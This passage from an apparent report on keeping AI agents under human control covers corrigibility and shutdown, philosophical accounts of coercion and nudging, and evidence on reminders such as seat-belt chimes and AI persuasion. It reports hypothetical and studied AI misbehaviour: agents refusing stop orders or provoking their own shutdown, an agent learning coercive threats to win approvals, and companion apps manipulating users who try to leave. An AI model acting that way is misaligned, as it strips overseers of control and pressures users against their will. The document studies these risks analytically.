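*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) goes furthest by proposing agents whose goal is to be shut down. If one of them escaped human control, it would switch itself off. However, an agent that cannot reach the button might do something alarming to make people press it, a risk Soares and colleagues identified with rewards that are too large. The paper argues that this problem is not so serious.

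These results are mostly about idealised agents, and developers cannot write such a goal directly into a language model. They have to train it, so much depends on what training produces. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a human override is a disadvantage to any agent that treats its goal as settled, but accepts that an agent uncertain of its goal is an exception. It also reports Christiano's argument that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could make corrigibility stable, with the agent helping to correct its own remaining errors. It concludes that no existing result settles which tendency would prevail.

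### Whose order, and what a stop does

An agent that stopped for anyone would be easy to sabotage. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including a malicious one. It says that designing agents that defer to legitimate authority but still refuse misuse is an unsolved problem. But refusing an order to act is different from refusing an order to stop. If an owner tells her agent to pay a bribe and it refuses, she keeps control, because nothing happens that she would need to stop. If it refuses to stop, she has lost control of whatever it is doing.

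The agent may also have several principals, such as its developer, the company that deploys it and the person using it. If the company tells it to stop a payment run and the developer's settings require it to finish, better training can't determine which instruction should prevail. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* treats this as partly a question of governance, which someone has to answer before the agent starts work.

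Stopping a system can itself do harm. A bill-paying agent can halt between two payments without much trouble, but an infusion pump that stops halfway through a treatment may injure the patient. According to *Corrigibility Transformation*, Carey and Everitt therefore require that shutdown be safe and that the system keep people well enough informed to know when to ask for it. Their formal model in *Human Control* (2023) distinguishes the agent's decision to obey from whether the system, including any other agents it has started, has shut down. For example, an agent that has handed half its work to three others can obey a stop order at once while the others keep running.

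## Forcing, coercing, nudging and reminding

An agent can pressure its owner to act even if she can stop it at any moment. It might repeat a request every minute until she approves a payment, or keep her accounts closed until she answers a question. This is the second sense of being forced to act, in which a machine pressures someone who would rather do nothing. Some of this pressure is harmless, some is coercive, and many designs fall in between.

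### What coercion is

Robert Nozick, whose theory of knowledge gave the tracking condition its name, published the most influential modern analysis of coercion in 1969. In the slightly simplified version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, P coerces Q into not doing A if and only if:

1. P wants to keep Q from choosing A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. According to the claim, P will respond to A with some consequence that makes A less attractive to Q than not doing it.
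4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Q refrains partly to make that consequence less likely.

Suppose the supplier of the bill-paying agent has the agent tell the owner that it will stop paying her staff unless she renews her contract tonight. The supplier wants to keep her from leaving, she believes the message, and she renews so that her staff get their wages. All six conditions hold. If the agent had told her that wages would stop because her bank was closing the account, the message would have been a warning, because the supplier would not be stopping them.

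Nozick's account covers only pressure that works through a person's will. A car that won't start removes an option without making a threat, which older writers and a few recent ones would also count as coercion. The account also covers only successful coercion, so if the owner ignores the message, nobody has coerced her. The Encyclopedia points out that the difference between success and failure may be only the victim's mood that day. Some philosophers therefore call an attempt "coercive" whether or not anyone gives in. That usage is better for judging designs, since a manufacturer builds the same alarm for all owners, whether or not they give in.

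### Threats, offers and the baseline

Threats and offers have the same logical form. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. Philosophers usually distinguish them by comparing the outcome the person likes less with a baseline, the situation she would have been in without the proposal. A passer-by would normally keep her wallet and come to no harm, so being killed is worse than her baseline and the robber's proposal is a threat. A customer who turns down a holiday package is no worse off than she was before, so the salesman has made an offer.

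Another of Nozick's examples shows that "normally" is ambiguous. A slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip today's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer when compared with what the slave expects, but a threat when compared with how people ought to treat him. Nozick resolved this by using whichever baseline the recipient prefers. Alan Wertheimer's test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the current standard, uses a moral baseline. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the person worse off than she ought to be, and the threat coerces her only if she has no reasonable choice but to give in.

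A moral baseline is especially useful for software, because a supplier can change what its customers expect. If an agent has frozen its owner's payments every month until she fills in a survey, she will expect the freeze, and a proposal to lift it in return for the survey will look like an offer. But she has paid for a service that pays her bills, so the proposal is a threat.

In David Zimmerman's example, an employer offers a destitute person on an island work for a pittance, while preventing anyone from building a boat to leave. Zimmerman calls the offer coercive. One could reply that the employer coerces the person by banning boats, and that the offer only exploits this. Either way, a supplier that blocks customers from exporting their records can't defend a harsh renewal price by saying that customers are free to leave. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) makes a related point about online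 services that become essential for ordinary transactions.

### Whether a machine can coerce

Nozick's first condition requires the coercer to have an aim, and a door chime has none. The simplest answer is that designers coerce people through machines, as a robber might through a written note. This fits ransomware, which locks a person's files until she pays the criminals behind it. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, takes a similar view of responsibility in general, arguing that machines may choose their actions but their designers have already determined the beliefs and desires behind those choices.

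The answer is less convincing when a machine learns something its designers never intended. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) imagines an Instagram engineer who builds a program to show people interesting videos. The program learns that extremist propaganda holds people's attention even when it disgusts them. The article proposes that such behaviour is manipulative if it tends to bypass people's rational decision-making and occurs partly because of that tendency.

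Coercion could be defined in a similar way. Suppose developers reward an agent for getting its requests approved, and it starts adding that it will otherwise leave the day's other invoices unpaid. The agent adds this sentence because owners give in to it, even though no engineer chose it. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018) analysed programs like this one, whose reward depends on what the user does, and distinguished coercion from deception, trading and nudging. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) judged that AI systems were increasingly able to coerce people with threats or blackmail, but could not yet do so by violence.

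Calling the agent coercive need not excuse its supplier. The Cardiff article concludes that companies must take precautions before they release such systems. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that the law can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for specific purposes without making the system a legal person, and that people would remain responsible. This also seems right for the owner, who needs someone to compensate her and remove the sentence, whichever party counts as the coercer.

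### Forcing functions

A forcing function is a design that blocks the next step until the user has done something. Donald Norman described three kinds in *The Design of Everyday Things* (1988):

- An interlock makes steps happen in the right order. A microwave oven, for example, will not run with its door open.
- A lock-in keeps an operation going so that nobody ends it too early. A word processor may refuse to close until the user has decided whether to save.
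- A lockout keeps people away from a dangerous place or action. A gate on the stairs at ground level can stop people who are fleeing a fire from running on down to the basement.

Most forcing functions are not troublingly coercive, because they prevent things hardly anyone wants to do, such as running a microwave with the door open. They become troubling when they make people do something they have a reason not to do. *Everyday things & persuasive technology* (Lockton, 2005) quotes Norman's warning that people may deliberately disable a forcing function that burdens them too much, and that it has to be reliable and recognise legitimate exceptions. *Ethical Aspects of Behavior Steering Technology* (Brey, 2006) illustrates both problems with a 1970s seat-belt interlock that made drivers buckle up heavy parcels and that many drivers had removed.

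### Nudges and how easily people can resist them

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the word "nudge" in a 2008 book. A nudge changes how options are presented in a way that predictably shifts behaviour, without removing any option or changing incentives much. Their best-known example is a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level at the start of the queue.

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch objected in 2010 that nudges which bypass people's reasoning reduce their control over their own evaluations and choices, even when every option stays open. Hausman later observed in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that such nudges are meant to correct flaws in people's deliberation by using the same mental mechanisms that cause the flaws.

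Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, responded by tightening the definition. On this account, a nudge works mainly through quick, shallow thinking. It must leave the person with at least the options she had before, and she must be able to resist it effortlessly if she wants to. An influence that preserves her options but is not easy to resist is a "behavioural prod", such as a television advertisement that reads out a drug's side effects in a monotone over pictures of butterflies and happy people.

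A person can easily resist an influence only if she can notice the pressure and check her impulse to go along with it, and nothing in her circumstances seriously weakens either ability. Saghai cites psychological evidence that people with settled aims tend to notice when they are acting against them. But time pressure, stress, fatigue, distraction and deference to apparent authority make this harder, and overseers often work under these conditions. A brightly coloured "approve" button may be a nudge when a rested owner reads a single request but a prod when she reads her fortieth at midnight.

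Saghai assesses public policies by how the average member of the target group would respond. *Shifting the concept of nudge*, a reply, holds that the test must be applied from the perspective of the person being influenced. Designers can rarely do this for each user, but they can at least try a prompt on tired people. The test also doesn't cover people who have no preference yet. Saghai accepts this, since someone who doesn't care either way has no contrary wish to act on. A new user choosing an agent's permissions is often in this position.

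### Manipulation and hypernudges

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. Coercion is different because it leaves her judgement intact. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) uses Wood's definition of coercion, in which the coercer leaves the victim only one acceptable option and relies on her to choose it rationally.

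A coerced overseer therefore usually knows that something is wrong and can complain about it, while a manipulated one may report that she feels entirely in control. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues, against Susser and colleagues, that the extent to which manipulation reduces people's autonomy has to be tested empirically for each technology.

In *Hypernudge*, Yeung (2017) extended the idea of a nudge to systems that use large amounts of data to steer people's attention and choices. Unlike a cafeteria shelf, which looks the same to everyone, a hypernudge is continuously adjusted to one person. Suppose an agent's software learns that the owner approves almost anything after four on a Friday, especially if the request mentions a deadline, and starts sending its doubtful requests then. Each request might count as an ordinary nudge if she saw it on a quiet morning. But the software picks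 the moments when she is least able to resist, so the series as a whole fails Saghai's second test. She would also struggle to discover this, because she never sees what the software shows to anyone else.

### From information to lockout

Suppose the firm's owner wants to pay a new supplier at once, and the agent has found that nobody has verified the bank details. Its designers could have it respond in any of these ways:

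| Measure | What the agent does | What she must do to pay anyway | What that costs her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Shows that the details are unverified | Pay as usual | Nothing, or a moment's reading |
| Reminder | Sends a message about the missing check | Dismiss or ignore it | A short interruption |
| Recommendation | Advises her to phone the supplier first | Reject the advice | Perhaps having to justify this later |
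| Default | Sets the payment to "hold" | Change the setting | A click, if she notices the setting |
| Delay | Sends the money after an hour | Wait | An hour, and perhaps a late fee |
| Required acknowledgement | Waits until she ticks "I have checked" | Tick the box | A click, and a lie if she has not checked |
| Limit with override | Blocks the payment unless she enters a code | Enter the code | Some effort, and a record of what she did |
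| Lockout | Blocks the payment with no way round | Pay by other means, if she has any | The trouble of doing so, or the purchase itself |

The order is only approximate, since the last two columns can vary a lot within a row. A reminder that returns every ten seconds is more burdensome than a code she has to enter once. An hour's delay does no harm if she is paying a bill due on Friday, but it defeats the purpose if she is buying a pump for a flooded basement. "Lockout" is also stricter here than in Norman's usage, which includes a gate on the stairs that people can open if they need to reach the basement.

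Saghai warns against assuming that a more controlling influence is always more wrong. A deceptive recommendation can be worse than a disclosed lockout, because the owner at least knows about the lockout.

### Five hard cases

A supervising driver takes his hands off the wheel, and the car chimes until he puts them back. At first the chime is a reminder, since he may not have noticed that his hands were off. After a few seconds he knows, and the chime becomes a penalty that only makes it unpleasant to carry on. By Wertheimer's test, this is hardly coercion on a five-minute trip, since he can put up with the noise. On a five-hour trip he might have no reasonable choice but to give in, though even then the chime is a threat only if he is entitled to drive with his hands in his lap.

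On many trains, the driver has to press a vigilance button or pedal at intervals. If he doesn't, an alarm sounds, and if he still doesn't respond, the brakes stop the train. Pressing the button is meant to show that he is ready to act, and it makes the journey depend on an action that the train would not otherwise need. Nozick's conditions for coercion seem to hold, because the railway wants to keep the driver from sitting idle and he presses partly to avoid the braking. Measured against a moral baseline, however, he faces no threat, because nobody is entitled to carry passengers while asleep. The check is also limited, since a drowsy driver may press the button from habit and still miss a red signal.

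An alcohol interlock lets a car start only after the driver has blown into a tube and the device has found little or no alcohol. It takes away a drunk driver's option of driving, which Saghai would call choice elimination, and delays a sober driver by a few seconds. For a convicted driver whom a court would otherwise have banned from driving, the interlock is an offer that restores some of his freedom. A government that required one in every new car, however, would impose a small burden on millions of people who never drink and drive. Norman's warnings also apply, because a false reading strands a sober driver and the device can't recognise an emergency, such as when someone who has had two glasses of wine needs to escape a wildfire. An override that reports each use to the authorities would help her, but some drunk drivers would use it when there was no emergency.

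A website's consent banner shows a large "accept all" button and puts the refusal two screens further on. This isn't coercion, because nobody makes a threat and users can still refuse. But a hurried reader can't easily resist it, so it is a prod rather than a nudge. If the designers hid the refusal because they expected hurried people not to look for it, it is also manipulation by Susser and colleagues' definition. Clicking "accept" is then poor evidence of consent, for much the same reason that Simmons's chairman can't require objectors to do a back handspring. A permission prompt for an AI agent has the same fault if "approve" is a button and "refuse" is hidden in a menu.

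In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. A deposit contract is a similar modern arrangement in which a patient gives money to a doctor, who returns it in instalments as the patient meets agreed goals such as losing weight. Saghai describes this as a disincentive that people impose on themselves because it is hard to resist.

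When Ulysses's crew keep him tied to the mast, they use force against what he wants at that moment, but on terms he set. His order is a good model because he knew about the song in advance and the restraint would end once the ship passed the island. Someone who asks a betting app to shut her out for a month is in the same position if she chose calmly and knows how long it will last. Such instructions can go wrong in an emergency they don't mention. If the ship caught fire, an obedient crew would leave Ulysses tied up, so anyone who asks to be compelled should also say when the compulsion must stop.

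### A reminder that does not coerce

These cases suggest five criteria for a reminder that leaves the person free to do nothing:

1. It tells her something true that she may not know or may have forgotten.
2. She can end it with one easy action, without doing what it recommends.
3. Ignoring it brings no penalty beyond what would have happened anyway.
4. It stays silent afterwards unless something relevant changes.
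5. It comes when she has enough time and attention to disagree.

The agent's message about a missing bank check can meet all five criteria. It fails the second if she can dismiss it only by holding the payment, and the third if the agent handles her other bills more slowly because she ignored it. The fourth allows a second reminder when the payee's details change again, but not a reminder every minute until she answers.

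A fire alarm meets few of these criteria, and it should not stop after one chime. Designers sometimes have good reason to use more pressure than a reminder allows. They should then defend the measure as compulsion instead of calling it a reminder.

### Harm to others

The best defence of compulsion is that it protects people other than the one compelled. A driver who risks only himself can say that it is his own business, but he can't say this when he endangers a pedestrian, who never agreed to the risk and may be unable to avoid it. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill held that protecting others is the only end for which society may compel someone against his will. His principle makes harm to others necessary for compulsion but doesn't imply that it is always sufficient. Kant argued more directly that coercion, though it hinders freedom, can be right when it prevents someone from hindering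 the freedom of others. An interlock that stops a drunk person from driving protects other people's freedom to use the road.

On a moral baseline, one might say that the interlock doesn't coerce the drunk driver, since he had no right to drive. The Encyclopedia notes that such accounts have trouble explaining how coercion could ever be justified, though most people think it is in law enforcement. It seems clearer to admit that the device compels him and then ask whether this is justified. Otherwise a government could avoid the question by declaring that people have no right to do what its machines prevent.

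Brey argues that compulsion by a machine can be justified when doing without it would do more harm than the loss of liberty, for instance because milder measures have failed. The decision should be made through a democratic procedure rather than left to engineers, and some basic rights should never be violated. A car that refused to enter parts of a city whenever the authorities disapproved would violate freedom of movement, whatever its benefits. Brey also wants the manufacturer and the user to know, before anyone uses the device, who is responsible if it causes harm.

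Saghai is more permissive about minor liberties, which matter so little to the overall shape of a person's life that a public authority with a legitimate aim need not always choose the mildest measure to restrict them. Being free to drive without first blowing into a tube is plausibly one of these liberties. But people would encounter many such devices in a day, and Brey thinks autonomy is at risk when machines begin to shape people's plans as well as their movements.

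The argument also limits when a system should compel a person to respond. A train driver is responsible for hundreds of passengers, which is a good reason to make him prove every minute or so that he is awake. An agent that sorts its owner's holiday photographs endangers nobody else, so there is no comparable reason for it to make her press a button if she stops responding.

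## How well reminders work

A reminder that people can ignore is useful only if it gets some of them to act. Seat belts are a good test because American regulators have tried almost every degree of pressure to get people to wear them, and observers at the roadside can count how many do.

### Seat belts

In the early 1970s, only 12 to 15 per cent of Americans wore seat belts. From August 1973, the road-safety agency NHTSA required an interlock on new cars that had no automatic protection such as air bags. The interlock was a forcing function, because the engine wouldn't start until the people in front had fastened their belts. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) cites a survey at 138 sites in which 59 per cent of drivers of 1974 cars wore belts, compared with 28 per cent in 1973 cars, which had only a buzzer and a light.

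Congress ended the seat belt interlock requirement about a year after it began. According to the National Academies, the public was hostile because many people found the belts clumsy and uncomfortable, the sensors that detected occupants were unreliable, and no law yet required anyone to wear a belt. Some drivers learned to disable the interlock, and others complained to their representatives. Congress also barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks or any buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. Both prohibitions were still in the U.S. Code (2009) 35 years later, but a 2012 law relaxed them.

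The eight-second limit had no scientific basis, and the chime that NHTSA then required achieved almost nothing. These are the main comparisons from the period, with a later one for longer reminders:

| Device | Belt use without it | Belt use with it |
|---|---|---|
| Buzzer and light for at least a minute (1972 cars) | 23% | 25% |
| Interlock (1974 cars, compared with 1973 cars with buzzers) | 28% | 59% |
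| Eight-second chime and light (rental cars) | 12.8% | 13.1% |
| Most types of enhanced reminder (later cars) | 85% | about 88–89% |

The last row comes from NHTSA observations of ordinary drivers. Only 15 per cent of drivers were unbelted to begin with, so a difference of three or four percentage points means the reminders may have got about a quarter of them to buckle up. People who bought cars with better reminders may also have differed from other drivers in ways that affected belt use.

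Buzzers had appeared much more effective in an earlier trial in rental cars. Drivers wore belts on about half of trips in cars with buzzers and on 23 per cent in cars without. The Transportation Research Board attributes this result partly to the fact that people seldom tamper with a car they have hired. A third of the drivers said they would disconnect the device in their own car, and in 1974 many owners did. A short trial in a borrowed car can therefore overstate how well a device will work once its owner is annoyed enough to disconnect it.

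The same caution applies to the best recent comparison, Kidd and Singer's *The effects of persistent audible seat belt reminders and a speed-limiting interlock* (2019). Kidd and Singer lent cars to 49 people who sometimes drove unbelted and had recently been fined for it. They compared stronger devices with a weak reminder that chimed three times for seven seconds, and added data from 32 similar drivers in an earlier study. A 90-second chime raised belt use by 30 per cent, a chime that never stopped by 34 per cent, and an interlock that held the car to 15 miles an hour by 33 per cent. An interlock on the gear lever raised it by 16 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

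So the interlocks did no better than the long chimes, and more people found ways around the speed-limiting one. *Belt reminders can be just as effective as interlocks* (2019), a summary by IIHS, the insurers' research institute that ran the study, describes drivers who buckle the belt behind their backs or sit on it. It also reports that the speed-limiting interlock suddenly slowed two participants' cars because it mistook groceries or other objects for an unbelted passenger. Participants in the main study found interlocks less acceptable than reminders. In a companion study, people who tried each device on a short drive found interlocks and reminders equally acceptable, perhaps because they had not had to drive with them for a week.

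The comparison between the two long chimes matters most here. The endless chime is a penalty that lasts until the driver buckles up, whereas a driver who objects to belts can wait out the 90-second chime. Yet the shorter chime worked nearly as well. Only 33 people heard the 90-second chime and 16 the endless one, so the study can't rule out a real difference. But Kidd's explanation is plausible: many people forget to buckle up, and a persistent chime works well for them. Eight seconds is too short even to remind people who forget. General Motors found that 70 per cent of drivers buckle up some time after starting the car, and many drivers told researchers that they ignored the chime, couldn't hear it over the radio, or had forgotten it by the end of the driveway.

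American regulators have nevertheless chosen the stronger version. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2025) requires a front-seat chime that sounds whenever the car is moving at 10 kilometres an hour or more, until the person buckles up. In April 2026, NHTSA delayed the deadline to September 2028 after manufacturers said they needed more time. The agency expects the front-seat chimes to save about 22 lives a year, while IIHS calculated that persistent reminders in every car could save up to 1,489. The estimates presumably differ largely because NHTSA counted only what its rule would add, and about 93 per cent of 2022 models already had a chime lasting at least a minute and a half. Ratings have also had some influence. IIHS (2024) reports that the share of tested models with a good (loud and persistent) reminder rose from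 17 to 62 per cent within about two years of its first ratings.

### Speed assistance

Speed assistance compares the car's speed with the legal limit, usually from a digital map. An advisory version only informs the driver. An overridable version holds the car to the limit unless the driver overrides it, and a fixed version does not let the driver override it.

*ISA-UK* (Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues, 2008) tested the overridable version on 79 British drivers, who each used a modified car for six months. The system was off for the first month, on for the next four and off again for the last. It reduced the throttle, and braked if necessary, when the car went over the speed limit. The driver could override it by pressing a button on the steering wheel or pushing the accelerator to the floor, and it came back on when the car's speed fell below the limit.

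Drivers sped less on most types of road while the system was on. When the researchers switched it off, speeding returned to about its old level, so the drivers had not formed a lasting habit after four months of assistance. They had become less likely to think that speeding would save time, but more likely to think that it would make them feel good. They felt no less in control of their speed than before, perhaps because they could override the system so easily.

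Drivers overrode the system most on 70 mph roads, but even there for less than a fifth of the distance. Men, younger drivers and people who had said beforehand that they intended to speed overrode it more than others. *Would those who need ISA use it* reports lower use of a voluntary system, which drivers engaged for about half of their driving time. Those who enjoyed speeding used it least. The default setting may explain part of the difference. Carsten and colleagues' system switched itself on. In an earlier British project, drivers had to switch the system back on at every change of limit, and they used it less as they got to know it.

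From results like these, Carsten and colleagues predicted how many injury crashes each version would prevent if cars had it. They used three sets of assumptions, and these figures come from the one that gave the smallest benefits overall:

| Version | Fewer injury crashes, 30 mph roads | Fewer injury crashes, 70 mph roads |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | 1% | 4% |
| Overridable | 20% | 9% |
| Fixed | 34% | 18% |

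On this estimate, the overridable version gives more than half the benefit of the fixed one in towns, and about half on fast roads. The estimate depends heavily on models of how crash risk varies with speed. In *Lavia*, Driscoll, Page and colleagues (2007) compared the same three kinds of system using speeds from a French trial, and concluded that the version drivers could switch on and off would prevent the most deaths and serious injuries. In both studies, a system that only informs the driver is not the best choice, but together they don't settle whether removing the override would save more lives.

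Since July 2024, all new cars sold in the European Union have had to include speed assistance. Manufacturers can choose a warning sound, a vibration, an accelerator that pushes back, or automatic slowing. The driver can always override the system by pressing the pedal and can turn it off, but it is on again the next time the car starts. Having to turn it off on every trip puts mild pressure on drivers to leave it on. The rule's main weakness is that a manufacturer can comply with a sound alone, which is close to the advisory version, and a driver who finds the sound irritating may turn it off before leaving home.

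### Drug alerts and text messages

When a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact badly, hospital software usually shows an alert. In a 2006 review of research on such alerts, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of them. Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that doctors overrode about 53 per cent of alerts for outpatients in the United States. Reviewers judged about half of the overrides in a sample to be appropriate, for instance because the patient had already taken the drug safely. An override rate therefore reflects both good judgement and inattention, as the bookkeepers' rates of objection do.

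A hospital that wants fewer overrides can make its alerts harder to dismiss. Strom and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in 2010, using alerts about an antibiotic that can cause dangerous bleeding in patients who take the blood thinner warfarin. Doctors who faced an almost complete block dropped the order after 57 per cent of alerts, compared with 13.5 per cent for doctors who followed the usual procedure. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

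Text messages about appointments put much less pressure on people. A 2013 Cochrane review by Gurol-Urganci and colleagues combined randomised trials and found that about 79 per cent of patients who received a text attended, compared with 68 per cent of those who received nothing. Phone calls worked about as well as texts. A patient who doesn't want to go can easily ignore the message, so the increase of 11 percentage points probably came mostly from people who had meant to go.

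Reminding people doesn't always help, even when it is nearly free. Choudhry and colleagues (2017) studied more than 50,000 Americans who were not taking their medicines regularly, and sent them either nothing or one of three simple aids, such as a pillbox or a bottle cap with a timer. None of the aids made a reliable difference to how regularly people took their medicines. Some of these people may have had reasons other than forgetting, such as side effects, and a pillbox doesn't work as a reminder if it is kept out of sight. A text message about an appointment, by contrast, reaches the patient shortly before she has to act and tells her what to do.

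### The dispute over nudges

To estimate how well nudges work in general, Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined more than 400 results from over 200 publications. They found an average effect of d = 0.43, which means a difference of 0.43 standard deviations between the groups. An effect of that size would put the average person in the nudged group ahead of about 67 per cent of the people who were not nudged.

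Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so an average of published results tends to be too high. Mertens and colleagues found signs of this themselves. Later that year, Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a correction for publication bias, and the average fell to 0.04 (interval 0 to 0.14). At 0.04, the average nudged person would be ahead of only about 52 per cent of people who were not nudged. The correction depends on assumptions about which studies are missing, and Maier and colleagues acknowledged that some nudges may still work, because results varied widely.

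DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided much of the problem by obtaining every trial, including the failures, run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test such measures for government agencies. Across these 126 trials, which covered 23 million people, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attributed most of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. The government teams also relied largely on letters and emails, which change behavior less than a new default does.

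The increase of 1.4 percentage points is the more believable estimate of what a typical letter or email can do. If an agency writes to a million people, 14,000 more of them might claim a benefit, which makes the reminder worthwhile. But an effect that small would be a poor basis for safety if one overseer had to catch one dangerous payment. The average also can't be used to predict whether a particular reminder will work, because the category includes both a text about tomorrow's appointment and a leaflet about healthy eating.

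### Why alarms lose their force

A seat-belt chime is nearly always right, and drivers can check it by glancing at their shoulder. Most alarms are wrong more often because they are meant to detect something rare.

Suppose a program checks 1,000 payments made by the bill-paying agent, and 10 of them are wrong. The program catches 8 of the 10. It also flags 5 per cent of the 990 good payments, which is about 50. The owner therefore receives 58 alarms, and the share that are true is

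8 / (8 + 50) ≈ 14 per cent.

The program is right about 948 of the 1,000 payments, so its supplier could advertise an accuracy of nearly 95 per cent. Its alarms are also informative, because a flagged payment is wrong 14 per cent of the time and an unflagged one only about 0.2 per cent. But six out of seven alarms waste the owner's time.

People adjust how often they respond to alarms according to how often the alarms are true. Bliss and colleagues (1995) gave volunteers a demanding task interrupted by alarms, and told them what share of the alarms would be true. Most of the volunteers responded to roughly that share. If the owner did the same and chose at random, she would check 14 per cent of her alarms and find about one of the eight wrong payments. If a less sensitive program caught only 6 wrong payments but raised only 5 false alarms, 55 per cent of its alarms would be true, and she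 would find about three wrong payments by the same calculation. She would do better to check all 58 alarms, and she should if each check takes a minute. A nurse with many patients may not have time to check every alarm. In a 2014 study of intensive-care units, Drew and colleagues recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from 77 beds in a month. They examined over 12,000 alarms for irregular heart rhythms and found that about 89 per cent were false.

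Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined the results of 20 studies and found that people did worse with an automated aid than without one when its reliability was below about 70 per cent. This figure is easy to misuse because reliability in such research usually means the share of cases that the aid gets right. The payment program passes on that measure although most of its alarms are false. For rare faults, a buyer should ask what share of the alarms will be true. For even half of its alarms to be true while it catches 8 wrong payments, the program could flag no more than 8 good ones, fewer than 1 in 100.

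Adding reminders can therefore reduce protection, much as repeated permission prompts tire the people who supervise AI agents. The designers of a new alert rarely suffer the consequences, because it draws staff attention away from every other alert on the ward.

### When the reminder can argue

Unlike a chime, which can only repeat itself, an AI system can answer a user's objections. De Freitas and colleagues (2025) studied how companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend, respond when a user says goodbye. In roughly two out of five farewells, the app sent a reply meant to keep the user there, such as an appeal to guilt or a hint that it had something to show her. In experiments, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, even though users could close the app at any moment. Curiosity and anger explained the effect better than enjoyment.

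Other experiments tested direct persuasion. Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a quiz and had a persuader discuss each question with them. A language model persuaded people to choose its answer more often than human persuaders did, although the humans could earn a bonus for succeeding. This held for both right and wrong answers, so people earned less when the model persuaded them to choose a wrong one. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate.

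The strongest result so far is in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by a group from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, again led by Hackenburg. AI systems persuaded people better than champion debaters did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The donations matter because people can change a stated opinion without giving anything up.

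None of this proves that people could not have resisted. Someone who gives to charity after hearing a good argument may simply agree with it, and an average doesn't show how the argument affected people who had firmly decided not to give. Saghai's test for whether a person can easily resist an influence starts with whether she notices it, but noticing may not be enough with AI persuasion. When Gallegos and colleagues (2025) told readers that an AI had written a message about public policy, the readers changed their views about as much as those who did not know. The model's arguments may also persuade a person through her reasoning rather than by bypassing it. To resist a long series of plausible claims, she has to check them, which takes far more effort than ignoring the food on a cafeteria shelf.

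A better test would record what people want beforehand, have the system argue for something else, and count how many keep their original choice. Yan's experiment with agent permissions came close to this. Participants often approved things they had earlier ruled out, even though no skilled persuader was behind the requests. An agent that gains from approval and is as persuasive as the systems in the 2026 preprint could seldom be refused, even if refusing took only one click. Its owner would be safer if the agent described its proposed action in a fixed format and a separate program that gains nothing from the owner's answer presented the case against it.

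## Assistance and personal autonomy

An assistant can take over a person's choices without pressuring her. Suppose the owner of the small firm lets her agent answer her messages as well as pay her bills. It declines the invitations she would have declined and thanks the people she would have thanked, and after a year she has no complaints. She can still switch it off whenever she likes. Whether she has lost anything depends on what personal autonomy is.

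### What makes a choice one's own

Most philosophers agree that an autonomous person acts on motives and reasons that are in some sense her own, but they disagree about what makes them hers. On an influential view held by Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, a desire is a person's own if she reflects on it and identifies with it. On this view, a smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes he didn't is not governing himself when he lights one. But people can identify with desires that somebody else has planted in them. John Christman therefore also asks how a person came to have a desire, and whether she would feel alienated from it if she thought critically about that history.

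These accounts place no limits on what someone may value. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, contrasts this approach with one that requires people to be able to revise their values in light of objective or fully reasonable ones. If a user turns down a well-paid job because she dislikes the number on the building, an assistant built on the first approach would help her write the refusal. On the second approach, her reason might be a sign that she isn't choosing autonomously.

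Endorsement is also of little use to someone who can't act on it. Many accounts therefore also require real options and competence, such as self-control and adequate information. A tenant may know how she wants to live but be able to afford only one flat. Relational accounts, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses under feminist philosophy, add a person's social circumstances. Catriona Mackenzie holds that it matters whether other people recognise someone as able to run her own life, and whether she sees herself that way. If a doctor puts every question to a patient's daughter, the patient is worse off in this respect, even if the daughter always gives the right answer.

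Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, groups the risks from AI under authenticity and agency. Authenticity concerns whether a person's beliefs and values are her own or the product of manipulation. A video feed that gradually gives someone extreme opinions threatens her authenticity. Agency concerns whether she can make and carry out decisions that matter in her life, which becomes harder if a benefits system wrongly cuts off her income. These problems need different remedies, since an appeals office for benefits decisions would not change what the video feed shows her.

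### Soft and hard paternalism

Help most obviously replaces a person's choice when it overrules her for her own good. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, and only because the person acting believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her good.

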